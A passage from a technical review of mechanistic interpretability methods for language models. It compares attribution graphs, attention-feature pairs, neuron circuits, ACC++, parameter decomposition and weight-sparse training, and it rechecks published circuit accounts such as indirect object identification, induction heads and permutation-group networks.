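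The largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the figures were 30 million features, 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the output of every MLP in the test model with the transcoder's output, the model's top prediction stayed the same on half of the test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so that easy tokens would not inflate the score.

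### From a transcoder to an attribution graph

A model that agrees with the original half the time is a weak basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected copy for each prompt:

1. Run the original model and record its attention weights and the divisors in its normalisation steps.
2. At each token and layer, calculate what the transcoder's reconstruction of the MLP output misses, and add it back as a constant, called an error node. The copy now gives exactly the same logits as the original.
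3. Hold the attention weights and divisors at their recorded values. The input to each learned feature is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error nodes.
4. Calculate each contribution and draw it as an edge in a graph that runs from the tokens to the logits.
5. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the answer.

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had already shown in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* that using transcoders and holding attention fixed turns the computation on a given input into a linear graph, which can be analysed with only one forward and one backward pass.

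An edge in the graph is the source feature's activation multiplied by a virtual weight that covers every route through the residual stream and the fixed heads. A route through one head contributes the product of activation, attention weight and virtual weight, just as it does for a neuron.

The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues rescale the absolute sizes of the edges into each node to sum to one, multiply them along each path, and add up these products over all paths from a node to the logits. Keeping about a tenth of the nodes typically reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by only 20%.

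One of their graphs shows how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote the initial of each word, which in turn activate features that promote "DAG". When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for one word, the features for its initial weakened, as the graph predicts.

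More general tests gave mixed results. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When the researchers made the same change in the corrected copy and in the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for paths that span a few layers than for paths through the whole model.

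### What fixed attention leaves out

Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph includes effects that pass through a head's values but misses those that act through its queries or keys. The gradient scores described earlier have the same drawback.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from the first "Sally" to the answer, which show that attention heads moved "Sally" to the end of the prompt. The graph doesn't show the induction step, in which the heads attend to "Sally" because it follows the first "Aunt". Suppose the first "Aunt" raises a head's attention to "Sally" from 0.1 to 0.9. With attention fixed at 0.9, the graph attributes all of the head's output to "Sally" and none to "Aunt", although removing the effect of "Aunt" on attention would cut that output by almost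 90%.

The intervention tests also miss effects that come from changes in attention, because Ameisen and colleagues kept attention fixed in them. In the acronym example, the word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect it acts mainly by changing where heads attend.

Some other parts of the computation are also missing:

- Error nodes have no inputs, so a trace stops when it reaches one. On a request for malware written in scrambled letters, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused.
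- The graph shows only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and recognising a famous name switches them off. That step is invisible unless the researcher adds the inactive features by hand.
- Learned features can be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They usually group similar features by hand, which takes time and involves judgement.

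An attribution graph also covers only one prompt. Virtual weights between features apply to all prompts, but many of them reflect interference. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this by weighting each connection by how often its two ends are active together:

weighted connection = virtual weight × average(a_s × a_t) / average(a_t),

where a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and the target. If the two are never active together, the result is zero. This removes much of the interference, but it also removes genuine inhibition, because a feature that reliably switches another one off is never active at the same time as it.

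### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing query and key side. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector as a sum of a few learned directions from a large collection, plus a constant and an error:

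x = sum of a_i f_i + constant + error,

where f_i is a learned direction and a_i is its activation. Substituting this sum for both vectors in the attention score xᵀ W_QK x′, where x′ belongs to the attended position, gives

score = sum over all pairs i, j of a_i a′_j (f_iᵀ W_QK f_j) + terms with a constant or an error.

Earlier calculations in this report varied a neuron's output on one side and kept the whole vector on the other. Here both sides consist of labelled parts, so a researcher can see which features match.

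For example, the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found that a query feature for "Mary" interacts with a key feature for the token after "Mary", and that features for the name of an aunt or uncle interact with each other. The cross terms were weak. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

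| Query feature | Key feature | Activations | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Mary" | token after "Mary" | 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| "Mary" | name of an aunt or uncle | 2 and 2 | 0 | 0 |
| name of an aunt or uncle | token after "Mary" | 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 |
| name of an aunt or uncle | name of an aunt or uncle | 1 and 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The score is 3.8. If the only other position has a score of 0, "Sue" receives 98% of the attention, compared with 69% without the first interaction. A hundred active features on each side would give 10,000 products, so researchers sort them and examine the largest.

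A researcher also needs to know which heads to examine. Features several layers apart can connect through a huge number of chains of heads, so Kamath and colleagues draw edges only between features in adjacent layers. Each edge then passes through at most one layer of heads, and head h contributes

a_s a_t (f_tᵀ W_OV f_s) × A,

where A is the head's attention weight between the two positions. The cost is that the MLPs no longer have a transcoder in their place. Attributions through them are not linear, and may hold only for small changes around one prompt.

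In the "Aunt Sally" graph, an attention head at the first "Sally" matches a query feature for first names with a key feature for titles such as "Aunt", and copies information about the title to "Sally". At the end of the prompt, other heads attend to "Sally" partly because it is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys of the relevant heads, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead of "Sally". They had to change 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this result, but fewer than half as many when they kept the other heads' attention fixed, which suggests that some of those other heads compensate.

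On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the original graph only linked the letter B to the answer B. The new analysis shows heads whose keys respond to features for a correct answer, and respond more strongly when the prompt calls for a choice of letter. Moving those features to another option shifted the model's answer. The trace ran into error nodes, so it remains unknown how the model decided that 1945 was correct.

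Kamath and colleagues also used the method to find a mechanism they had not expected. When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, one group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and another group does if they clash. The model did not seem to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also respond to sums, both correct ones such as 18 + 5 = 23 and incorrect ones.

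These are case studies, with no overall figure for how much of the model's attention the pairs explain. A list of pairs also explains an attention score rather than an attention weight. A head may attend to "Sally" because every other position has a low score, and finding the features responsible for those low scores still takes manual work. In many models, attention also depends on positional information that is not in the residual stream.

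### The case for the model's own neurons

Training transcoders or sparse autoencoders takes a lot of compute, and neither reproduces the model's activations exactly. Arora and colleagues argue that training them may be unnecessary, because circuits made of MLP neurons can be as small and faithful as those made of sparse-autoencoder features. Two changes to the usual comparison led to this result.

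The first change was the switch from MLP output coordinates to neuron activations. Neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than those built from autoencoder features. The second change, a different way of scoring neurons, removed this difference.

The usual method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient at several points between a neuron's activation on the altered prompt and its activation on the original. Arora and colleagues used ten points, which takes ten backward passes, and the estimate can be noisy in deep models. Their alternative, RelP, is the gradient score introduced earlier, which takes only one backward pass. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals. If a gated neuron multiplies 3 by 4, the usual calculation attributes 12 to each input, for a total of 24. Halving the gradient attributes 6 to each, so the total equals the actual output of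 12.

On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, this produced the circuit of about 200 neurons described earlier. The autoencoders in the comparison came from Llama Scope, a public collection. Arora and colleagues counted an autoencoder's error as an extra unit whenever it scored highly enough. Neuron circuits also did well when the researchers scored neurons without an altered prompt, which is useful for behaviours with no obvious opposite. Tests on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters supported the conclusion.

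The circuits were less compact when measured in connections between neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. They got the best results by counting only direct effects and excluding those that pass through intervening MLPs.

They also traced how the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 neurons and picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, for Dallas, Texas, states, capitals, saying a capital and saying "Austin". Anthropic's researchers had found similar groups with learned features in a different model. Scaling the activations of any group except the one for states changed the top prediction. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named capitals of other states.

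Neuron 8079 in layer 23 had a large effect on its own. It belongs to the circuit when its activation is negative. Scaling its activation could switch the model's answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 questions of this kind. A neuron like this is a good candidate for a starting point, even in a model with 8 billion parameters.

*Circuit Tracing* seems to support the opposite conclusion, because learned features beat neurons there on every measure. But in that comparison Ameisen and colleagues set all neurons below a chosen activation to zero. Arora and colleagues object that this does not show how well the same tracing method would work with the full set of neurons. The two tests also differ in difficulty, since running the whole model on the few strongest neurons per token is much harder than explaining the choice between "is" and "are" while every other neuron stays at its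 average.

The evidence is therefore strong that neurons give small circuits, but weaker that people can understand those circuits. A circuit of 200 neurons is no easier to read than one of 200 learned features if many of the neurons have several roles, and the researchers singled out fewer than a tenth of the neurons in the Dallas circuit as having clear descriptions. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their method also holds attention fixed, so it explains why a head attends somewhere no better than an attribution graph does.

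### Finding the signals that direct a head's attention

A researcher can also use the head's own QK matrix to find the directions it uses, without learning features first. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) introduced this idea as attention-causal communication (ACC). *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) refined it into a method called ACC++.

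Both rely on the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces. For a QK matrix,

W_QK = sum over k of σ_k u_k v_kᵀ,

where σ_k is a positive number, u_k is a direction on the query side and v_k is a direction on the key side. The score between a destination d and a source s becomes

S_ds = sum over k of σ_k (x_d · u_k)(v_k · x_s).

A head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 such pairs of directions. To find out why it attends from d to s, ACC++ proceeds as follows:

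1. Split the stream at d into the outputs of all earlier heads and MLP layers and the token embedding.
2. Split each output again into its parts along the directions u_k. Each part is a candidate signal, which consists of one component writing in one direction.
3. Estimate how much each candidate raises the attention weight on s.
4. Remove the highest-ranked candidates one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that caused the head to attend there.
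5. Do the same at the source with the directions v_k, then repeat the procedure for the earlier heads that wrote the signals.

Step 3 uses the attention weight after softmax, so a candidate that raises every position's score equally has no measured effect. The original ACC used a linear approximation of attention and picked components and directions separately, which added many unnecessary components to its circuits.

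The average circuit for indirect object identification shrank from 688 components and 7,086 connections to 87 components and 215 connections in Gemma-2 2B, and from 205 components and 639 connections to 85 components and 154 connections in GPT-2 small. Most signals used a single direction. ACC++ requires only one run of the model on the original prompt, without trained features or an altered prompt, so researchers can compare circuits across many prompts. Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's circuit for this task changes with the order of the names.

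The decomposition also helps with rotary position encoding. Franco and colleagues apply the rotation to the stream vectors first, so each head needs only one QK matrix instead of a different one for each distance. A bias in the queries and keys can go into the vectors in a similar way.

To label each signal, they gave a language model the texts where the signal was strongest and asked for a short description. A language model then judged whether the description fitted those texts better than random texts. By this criterion, 63% of signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. A description only has to do better than chance to pass, so it may still be imprecise. The share was lowest in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three, which is a concern for using the method on larger models.

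ACC++ treats each MLP layer as one component, but the same calculation works for a starting neuron with activation a. At the destination, it adds

a σ_k (w_out · u_k)(v_k · x_s)

to the score through direction k. This shows which of the head's directions the neuron writes to, where the query-side formula used earlier gives only the total.

The connections in an ACC++ circuit explain only attention. They leave out what a head copies through its values and what an MLP does with its input. An attribution graph covers roughly those computations but doesn't explain attention.

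*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) combines both kinds of path in a method called UNPACK. UNPACK starts with each component's contribution to the answer's logit and traces this credit back to the input tokens through MLP neurons and keys, with optional branches for queries and values. In GPT-2 small, it recovered three known links between heads in the indirect object circuit, including whether each used the query, key or value. In Pythia models from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the correct name received the most credit on every test prompt.

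That result alone is weak evidence, since the correct name would get credit even if the model just copied it. Better evidence is that the second mention of the repeated name lost its credit while the first kept it, and that this pattern disappeared when no name was repeated. However, UNPACK divides credit by fixed rules, such as giving queries, keys and values a third each, so a large path is worth testing but its size doesn't measure what an intervention would do.

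### Splitting the weight matrices

A transcoder imitates an MLP with a different kind of network, so nobody can be sure that it uses the same mechanism. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead split the model's own weight matrices into simple pieces, which they call subcomponents:

W x ≈ sum over c of w_c (r_c · x).

Each subcomponent reads along r_c and writes along w_c, like a neuron without an activation function. Only one of the two directions lies in the residual stream. For example, a subcomponent of W_Q reads from the stream and writes to the head's query, while a subcomponent of an MLP's output matrix reads from the neurons and writes to the stream. A matrix can have more subcomponents than dimensions, which allows for superposition.

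Many such decompositions exist, so training favours one in which each input needs few subcomponents. A second network predicts how important each subcomponent is at each token. The method then removes the unimportant ones, fully or partly and in many combinations, and checks that the model's output stays the same. Some combinations are random, and an optimiser chooses others to change the output as much as possible. Testing many combinations rules out explanations that work only when all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents are removed at once. It also discourages splitting one mechanism into many narrow pieces, as transcoders tend to do.

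Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, 205 of them at a typical token. Keeping only those marked as important raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Random removals raised it to 2.84. The decomposition held up fairly well when removals were optimised for 20 steps to cause damage, but after 160 steps the output had nothing in common with the original. The researchers point out that complete resistance may not be desirable, but this result shows that some supposedly unimportant subcomponents matter in certain combinations.

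The subcomponents gave a lower loss than transcoders trained in the usual way with the same number of active units. That advantage disappeared when the researchers trained and tested all the methods on a range of objectives.

The treatment of attention is the most useful part for tracing. Each attention score is a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents, and because a subcomponent can extend over all the heads in a layer, a single pair can describe what several heads do together. In the second layer, 15 query and 48 key subcomponents were in use, giving only 720 pairs. One pair is active on almost every token and directs attention to recent positions in most of the layer's heads. Removing its query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query subcomponents changed little. Another query subcomponent responds to forms of "be" and usually matters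 only after "it" or "there", because its matching key subcomponents respond to those words.

The model uses rotary encoding, so Bushnaq and colleagues calculated the strength of each pair separately at each distance. They also used subcomponents to build attribution graphs and to edit by hand how the model predicts emoticons. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a model of practical size.

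### Training for small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the model instead of the analysis. They trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. They then pruned the models to the parts needed for simple hand-written tasks. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the rest of the model could not easily replace it.

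The units are single neurons and single channels within attention heads, which avoids holding attention fixed or treating a whole head as one step. The circuits apply to a whole task rather than one prompt, and some are simple enough to draw on a whiteboard. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in Pythia-70M, an ordinary model.

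*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that making weights sparser makes circuits clearer but the model less capable. These models need so much compute to train and run that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues consider it unlikely that anyone will pretrain a frontier model this way. To partly address this, they trained sparse models together with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between the sparse model's activations and those of an existing ordinary model. Researchers could then use a circuit in the sparse model to choose what to test in the ordinary one, although the two may still compute the same thing differently.

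### Choosing a method

| Method | Unit | Treatment of attention | Largest model tested | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graphs | learned feature with one read and several write directions | fixed at recorded weights | Claude 3.5 Haiku | why heads attend; error nodes |
| Feature pairs | learned direction in the residual stream | score split into query-key pairs | Claude 3.5 Haiku | competition between positions; error terms |
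| Neuron circuits | MLP neuron | fixed at recorded weights | Gemma 2 9B | why heads attend; many neurons without clear labels |
| ACC++ | one component's output along one QK direction | traces what raises an attention weight | Gemma-2 2B | what heads copy and MLPs compute |
| UNPACK | heads and MLP neurons | credit passes through keys, optionally queries and values | Pythia-6.9B | path sizes depend on the rules for dividing credit |
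| Parameter decomposition | simple piece of a weight matrix | pairs of query and key pieces, across heads | 67-million-parameter model | lost performance; untested at scale |
| Weight-sparse training | neuron or attention channel | part of the circuit | models trained for the purpose | does not directly explain existing models |

Neuron circuits are the natural next step for someone who already has a starting neuron in an open model. They need no extra training, they have no error nodes, and their read and write directions come directly from the model. Attribution graphs are better when the neurons on the path have too many unrelated roles and someone has already trained a good transcoder for the model. Training a transcoder for a single question is rarely worth the effort.

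If the behaviour depends on where a head attends, as in copying or multiple choice, both of these methods will miss the main step. Feature pairs give the most readable explanation when sparse autoencoders are available for every layer. ACC++ is more practical when they are not, or when comparing many prompts. UNPACK quickly produces a list of whole paths to test.

Parameter decomposition suits small models when a researcher wants to edit the weights or study something that several attention heads do together. Weight-sparse training helps show what a complete circuit for a simple task can look like, but it is a poor choice for explaining a model already in use.

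These methods can be combined. A researcher can hold attention fixed and trace forward through neurons until the signal reaches a head, use the head's QK matrix to find out what made it attend where it did, and then continue from the head's output. The researcher still needs to test each link by intervening in the original model with attention free to change, because a test that holds attention fixed misses any effect that works by changing attention.

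## Incomplete and falsified circuit accounts, and what they are good for

A circuit account can be at fault in three ways, and each needs a different repair:

- An incomplete account leaves out parts or connections that matter, although what it does describe is correct. Miller and Neo's account of the " an" neuron is incomplete because nobody has found what activates the neuron. The repair is to add what is missing.
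- A narrow account is correct only for some inputs. In Chinchilla, the heads that pick an answer's letter seemed to track its place in the list, but this description partly failed when the researchers replaced the labels A to D with other letters. The repair is to state the limits or find a more general description.
- A wrong account names an algorithm that the model doesn't use, even if that algorithm would give the same answers. The repair is to replace it.

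A single faithfulness score doesn't show which of these faults an account has. A low score may come from a missing head or from failure on a few prompts, and even a circuit with a perfect score may be only one of several that fit the behaviour. Researchers have rechecked three well-known accounts closely enough to describe the faults of each in more detail.

### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

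Wang and colleagues claimed that GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" by finding all the names, discarding any that occurs twice and producing the one that is left. They assigned this work to 26 attention heads:

| Type of head | Number | Proposed role |
|---|---:|---|
| Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads | 9 | detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and where |
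| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | carry this information to the last position and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | attend to "Mary" and copy it |
| Backup name movers | 8 | copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing |
| Negative name movers | 2 | write against the name they attend to |

The S-inhibition heads mostly pass on position information, which the researchers traced to the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching in those heads' outputs from sentences with altered position information produced at least 88% of the drop in logit gap that came from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but not its position produced less than 8% of that drop. The induction heads therefore signal where "John" occurred before, instead of playing their usual role of predicting the token that followed it.

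Neel Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, called the result "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model", but it had several acknowledged gaps. Wang and colleagues did not know why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", and they did not have time to check whether the weights of the duplicate-token heads detect matching tokens. They also left the MLPs unexplained. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them together left the model unable to do the task.

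The negative name movers were the strangest part of the circuit, because they make the correct answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads hedge the model's predictions, so that a confident mistake costs less during training. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found a fuller explanation for one of them, head 7 in layer 10, by studying it on ordinary web text:

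1. Earlier components predict a token that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. The head attends back to "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

To check the last step against the weights, they passed each token in the vocabulary through the embedding, the first MLP layer, the head's OV matrix and the unembedding. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. They then selected pairs of positions in real text where the head's attention was strong. In 78.24% of these pairs, the attended token was among the ten that the head suppressed most. This percentage measures how often the head suppresses what it attends to strongly, not how much of its behaviour copy suppression explains.

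The QK matrix supports the second step. The researchers used a token's unembedding vector as the query, to stand for a prediction of that token, and compared it with the keys of all tokens. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the best match was the token's own key.

For an overall figure, McDougall and colleagues deleted almost everything the head does apart from copy suppression. They kept only its negative effect on the logit of each attended token, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They measured the change in the model's output with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical:

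effect explained = 1 − (divergence when only copy suppression remains) / (divergence when the head's direct effect is removed).

The result was 76.9%, so if removing the head's direct effect shifts the output by 0.100 on this measure, keeping only copy suppression reduces the shift to 0.023.

On the indirect object task, the name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the text, so the negative name mover suppresses it. That label was too narrow, because the head suppresses many kinds of token and the task only showed it acting on names. Copy suppression also explains part of the self-repair that Wang and colleagues found. When the name movers are missing, the negative heads have less to suppress, which accounts for 39% of the compensation by later heads. McDougall and colleagues did not explain what determines how strongly the head acts in a given context, or why training produces such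 heads.

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, added paths to the circuit. They used an early version of the QK decomposition from the previous section to trace backward from the three name movers on 256 prompts. They found a head in layer 2 that attends to the verb, such as "gave", and feeds both a previous-token head and an S-inhibition head, and a head in layer 4 that attends to the preposition at the end of the prompt and the word before it. They also found where early heads add information to the position of "Mary" that the name movers later use to find the name, and a dense set of parallel routes through layers 7 to 9. For most of the connections they tested, weakening the signal lowered the logit gap and strengthening it raised the gap.

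When Franco and Crovella kept only the most frequent connections, 52% of the heads in their trace belonged to the original circuit, and the trace recovered 69% of the original heads. Some disagreement was inevitable because a trace running backward from the name movers cannot reach the negative heads, which are in the same layer as the last name mover or a later one. The trace also cannot determine the role of the MLPs, which Franco and Crovella left out as well.

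The circuit describes how GPT-2 small does the task, and other models may do it differently. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that some heads with a large direct effect did not attend to either name. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a model with one layer and two heads on a symbolic version of the task, and it reached perfect accuracy. One head writes roughly the sum of the two names and the other roughly their difference:

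(Mary + John) + (Mary − John) = 2 × Mary.

The model had to handle only six names in two fixed patterns, and its training data contained all 60 possible sequences. This simplified task therefore has a simpler solution, which might not work on natural sentences.

The later studies mostly added to the original IOI account instead of overturning it. They left the roles of the name movers and S-inhibition heads unchanged but described the role of the negative heads more generally. The original description of at least one head was therefore too narrow.

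### Induction heads under causal scrubbing

The standard account of induction heads fits in one sentence, which makes it easy to overestimate. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a strict test for such accounts, based on resample ablation. If a hypothesis is correct, resampling every activation that it implies is irrelevant should leave the model's behaviour intact. For example, if a head's value is hypothesised to depend only on the current token, everything else that feeds into the value can come from another text.

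The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies the test to two induction heads in a language model with two layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. Suppose "Dursley" has occurred once, split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and the text has just reached "urs" again. The standard account makes three claims about how the induction head finds and copies "ley":

- its query comes only from the embedding of the current "urs";
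- its key comes only from what a previous-token head wrote at "ley";
- its value comes only from the embedding of "ley".

On tokens chosen because induction is often useful after them, the model had a loss of 0.160. Replacing the induction heads' outputs with those from another text raised it to 0.213. The score for a hypothesis is the share of this increase that it recovers:

recovered = (0.213 − loss under the hypothesis) / (0.213 − 0.160).

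The standard account recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The researchers then refined the hypothesis step by step:

| Hypothesis | Query alone | Key alone | Value alone | All together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Include every first-layer head, using its average attention to nearby tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
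| 3. Also keep the real attention patterns of four first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Return to hypothesis 2, but treat three heads as always attending to the current token when forming queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5. Add special cases for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The standard account was weakest on the query, partly because a match on two or three tokens, such as "D" and "urs" together, is better evidence of a repeat than a match on one. Three first-layer heads also attend to earlier copies of the current token. Because each copy has the same embedding, these heads write nearly the same output as they would if they attended only to the current token. Hypothesis 4 uses this simplification and loses only one percentage point on the query compared with hypothesis 3.

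The last refinement concerns the previous-token head, which doesn't always attend to the previous token. Its attention shifts after certain quotation marks, after "a" or "an", and when the current token is a full stop or "to". Sorting positions into typical and atypical ones recovered a further three points. The researchers acknowledge that this division is crude.

A higher score doesn't always mean a better explanation. A hypothesis that allows no replacements would score 100% but explain nothing. Hypothesis 3 scored highest because it left four heads almost untouched, so the fall from 91% to 86% in the next step was a reasonable trade-off for a more specific claim. The scores apply only to the selected tokens in one small model.

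As the standard account says, the induction heads match earlier text and copy what came next, and the previous-token head supplies much of the key. But the account was wrong to claim that each input comes from only one source. Before running the combined test, the researchers asked some of the people who had written the original paper on induction heads to guess the result, and their guesses were roughly right. These specialists already knew that the short description was a rough approximation, but a newcomer who read only that description could not have known.

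### Two algorithms for combining permutations

In the first two cases, the main problem was missing parts. Two teams disagreed more seriously about small networks that learn to combine permutations. They studied the same type of network but reached different conclusions about which algorithm it used.

A permutation is a reordering of items. Five items have 120 permutations, which form a group called S₅. The network receives two of them, a and b, and has to identify ab, the permutation equivalent to applying b and then a. It has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons between its embeddings and its unembedding.

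Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network uses representations. In mathematics, a representation assigns a matrix ρ to each member of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the members. Representations that cannot be split into smaller ones are irreducible, and S₅ has six of them apart from a trivial one. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

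1. Convert a and b to their matrices, ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply the matrices to get ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, calculate the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes c. The trace is largest when c = ab.

Adding hours on a clock is a simpler example. The matrices for seven and eight hours are rotations by 210 and 240 degrees. Multiplying them gives a rotation by 450 degrees, which is the same as 90 degrees, or three o'clock. The trace is twice the cosine of the angle between this result and the candidate, so "three" scores 2 and "four" scores 1.73.

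Chughtai and colleagues offered four kinds of evidence. In their main S₅ network, the traces of two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The embedding matrices were concentrated on the same two representations and had rank 17 out of a possible 120. The researchers also reported that they could extract ρ(ab) from the neurons, and that removing the parts of the network predicted by the algorithm destroyed performance while removing the rest did not. Because networks trained from different random starts used different representations, the researchers concluded that the algorithm was general but the choice of circuits was not.

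Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup and found that nearly every neuron's input takes only a few distinct values. Suppose a neuron helps to test whether ab moves the item in place 5 to place 1. Permutation b moves that item to some place k, and permutation a moves the item in some place m to place 1. The answer is yes only if k and m are the same. The network can test this by giving each place a number:

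| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Input from a, if m is this place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Input from b, if k is this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If k and m match, the inputs cancel and the neuron outputs 0. If m is 2 and k is 4, the inputs add up to 4 and the neuron fires, which rules out a match. If m is 4 and k is 2, they add up to −4. ReLU turns this into 0, so it looks like a match, and the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect the mismatch. Repeating the test for all 25 pairs of places identifies ab uniquely.

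The permutations that move the item in place 5 to a given place form a coset, which is a shifted copy of a subgroup. The subgroup here is the set of permutations that keep that item in place 5. The networks also used cosets of other subgroups. Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on the corresponding group for six items, and more than 99% of the neurons had inputs that varied less within cosets than overall. Removing the remaining neurons did not change accuracy in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks.

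The two accounts are hard to separate by their outputs. For the representation that contributed most in Chughtai and colleagues' main network, the trace has a simple meaning:

trace = (number of items that ab and c move to the same place) − 1.

The correct answer agrees with ab on all five items and scores 4. An answer that differs by one swap agrees on three and scores 2. A network could therefore produce these logits by counting agreements, without multiplying any matrices. Stander and colleagues proved a more general link between traces and the number of cosets that two permutations share, so the match between logits and traces is consistent with both accounts.

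Interventions gave better evidence. If neurons work by cancellation, reversing the sign of the input from *a* alone should destroy the network's accuracy, and reversing both inputs should leave it unchanged. Accuracy fell to 0% when only *a* was reversed and stayed at 100% when both were. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should improve the network, because one neuron could then detect mismatches in both directions, and the already tiny loss did fall further. The representation algorithm does not predict this improvement. Stander and colleagues also looked for the matrix multiplication that Chughtai and colleagues had reported, and found it only for the representation that records whether a permutation is odd or even, where each matrix is a single number.

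Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found structure that both teams had missed. Up to scaling, each neuron receives

input from a = v · ρ(a)p

input from b = −p · ρ(b)v′,

where p is a fixed vector, and v and v′ come from a small set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. For the main representation of S₅, this set contains five vectors, so each input can take only five values. This explains both earlier observations. The weights come from a representation, as Chughtai and colleagues found, and their values are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found.

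Wu and colleagues also used their explanation to prove lower bounds on accuracy. They built an idealised network from it, calculated how far the correct answer leads in that network, and bounded how much the real network could differ. Where the lead is large enough, the real network must be correct. For S₅, the method guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and ran three times as fast as checking every input. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. For the other 55%, the explanation may be wrong or the bound may be too loose.

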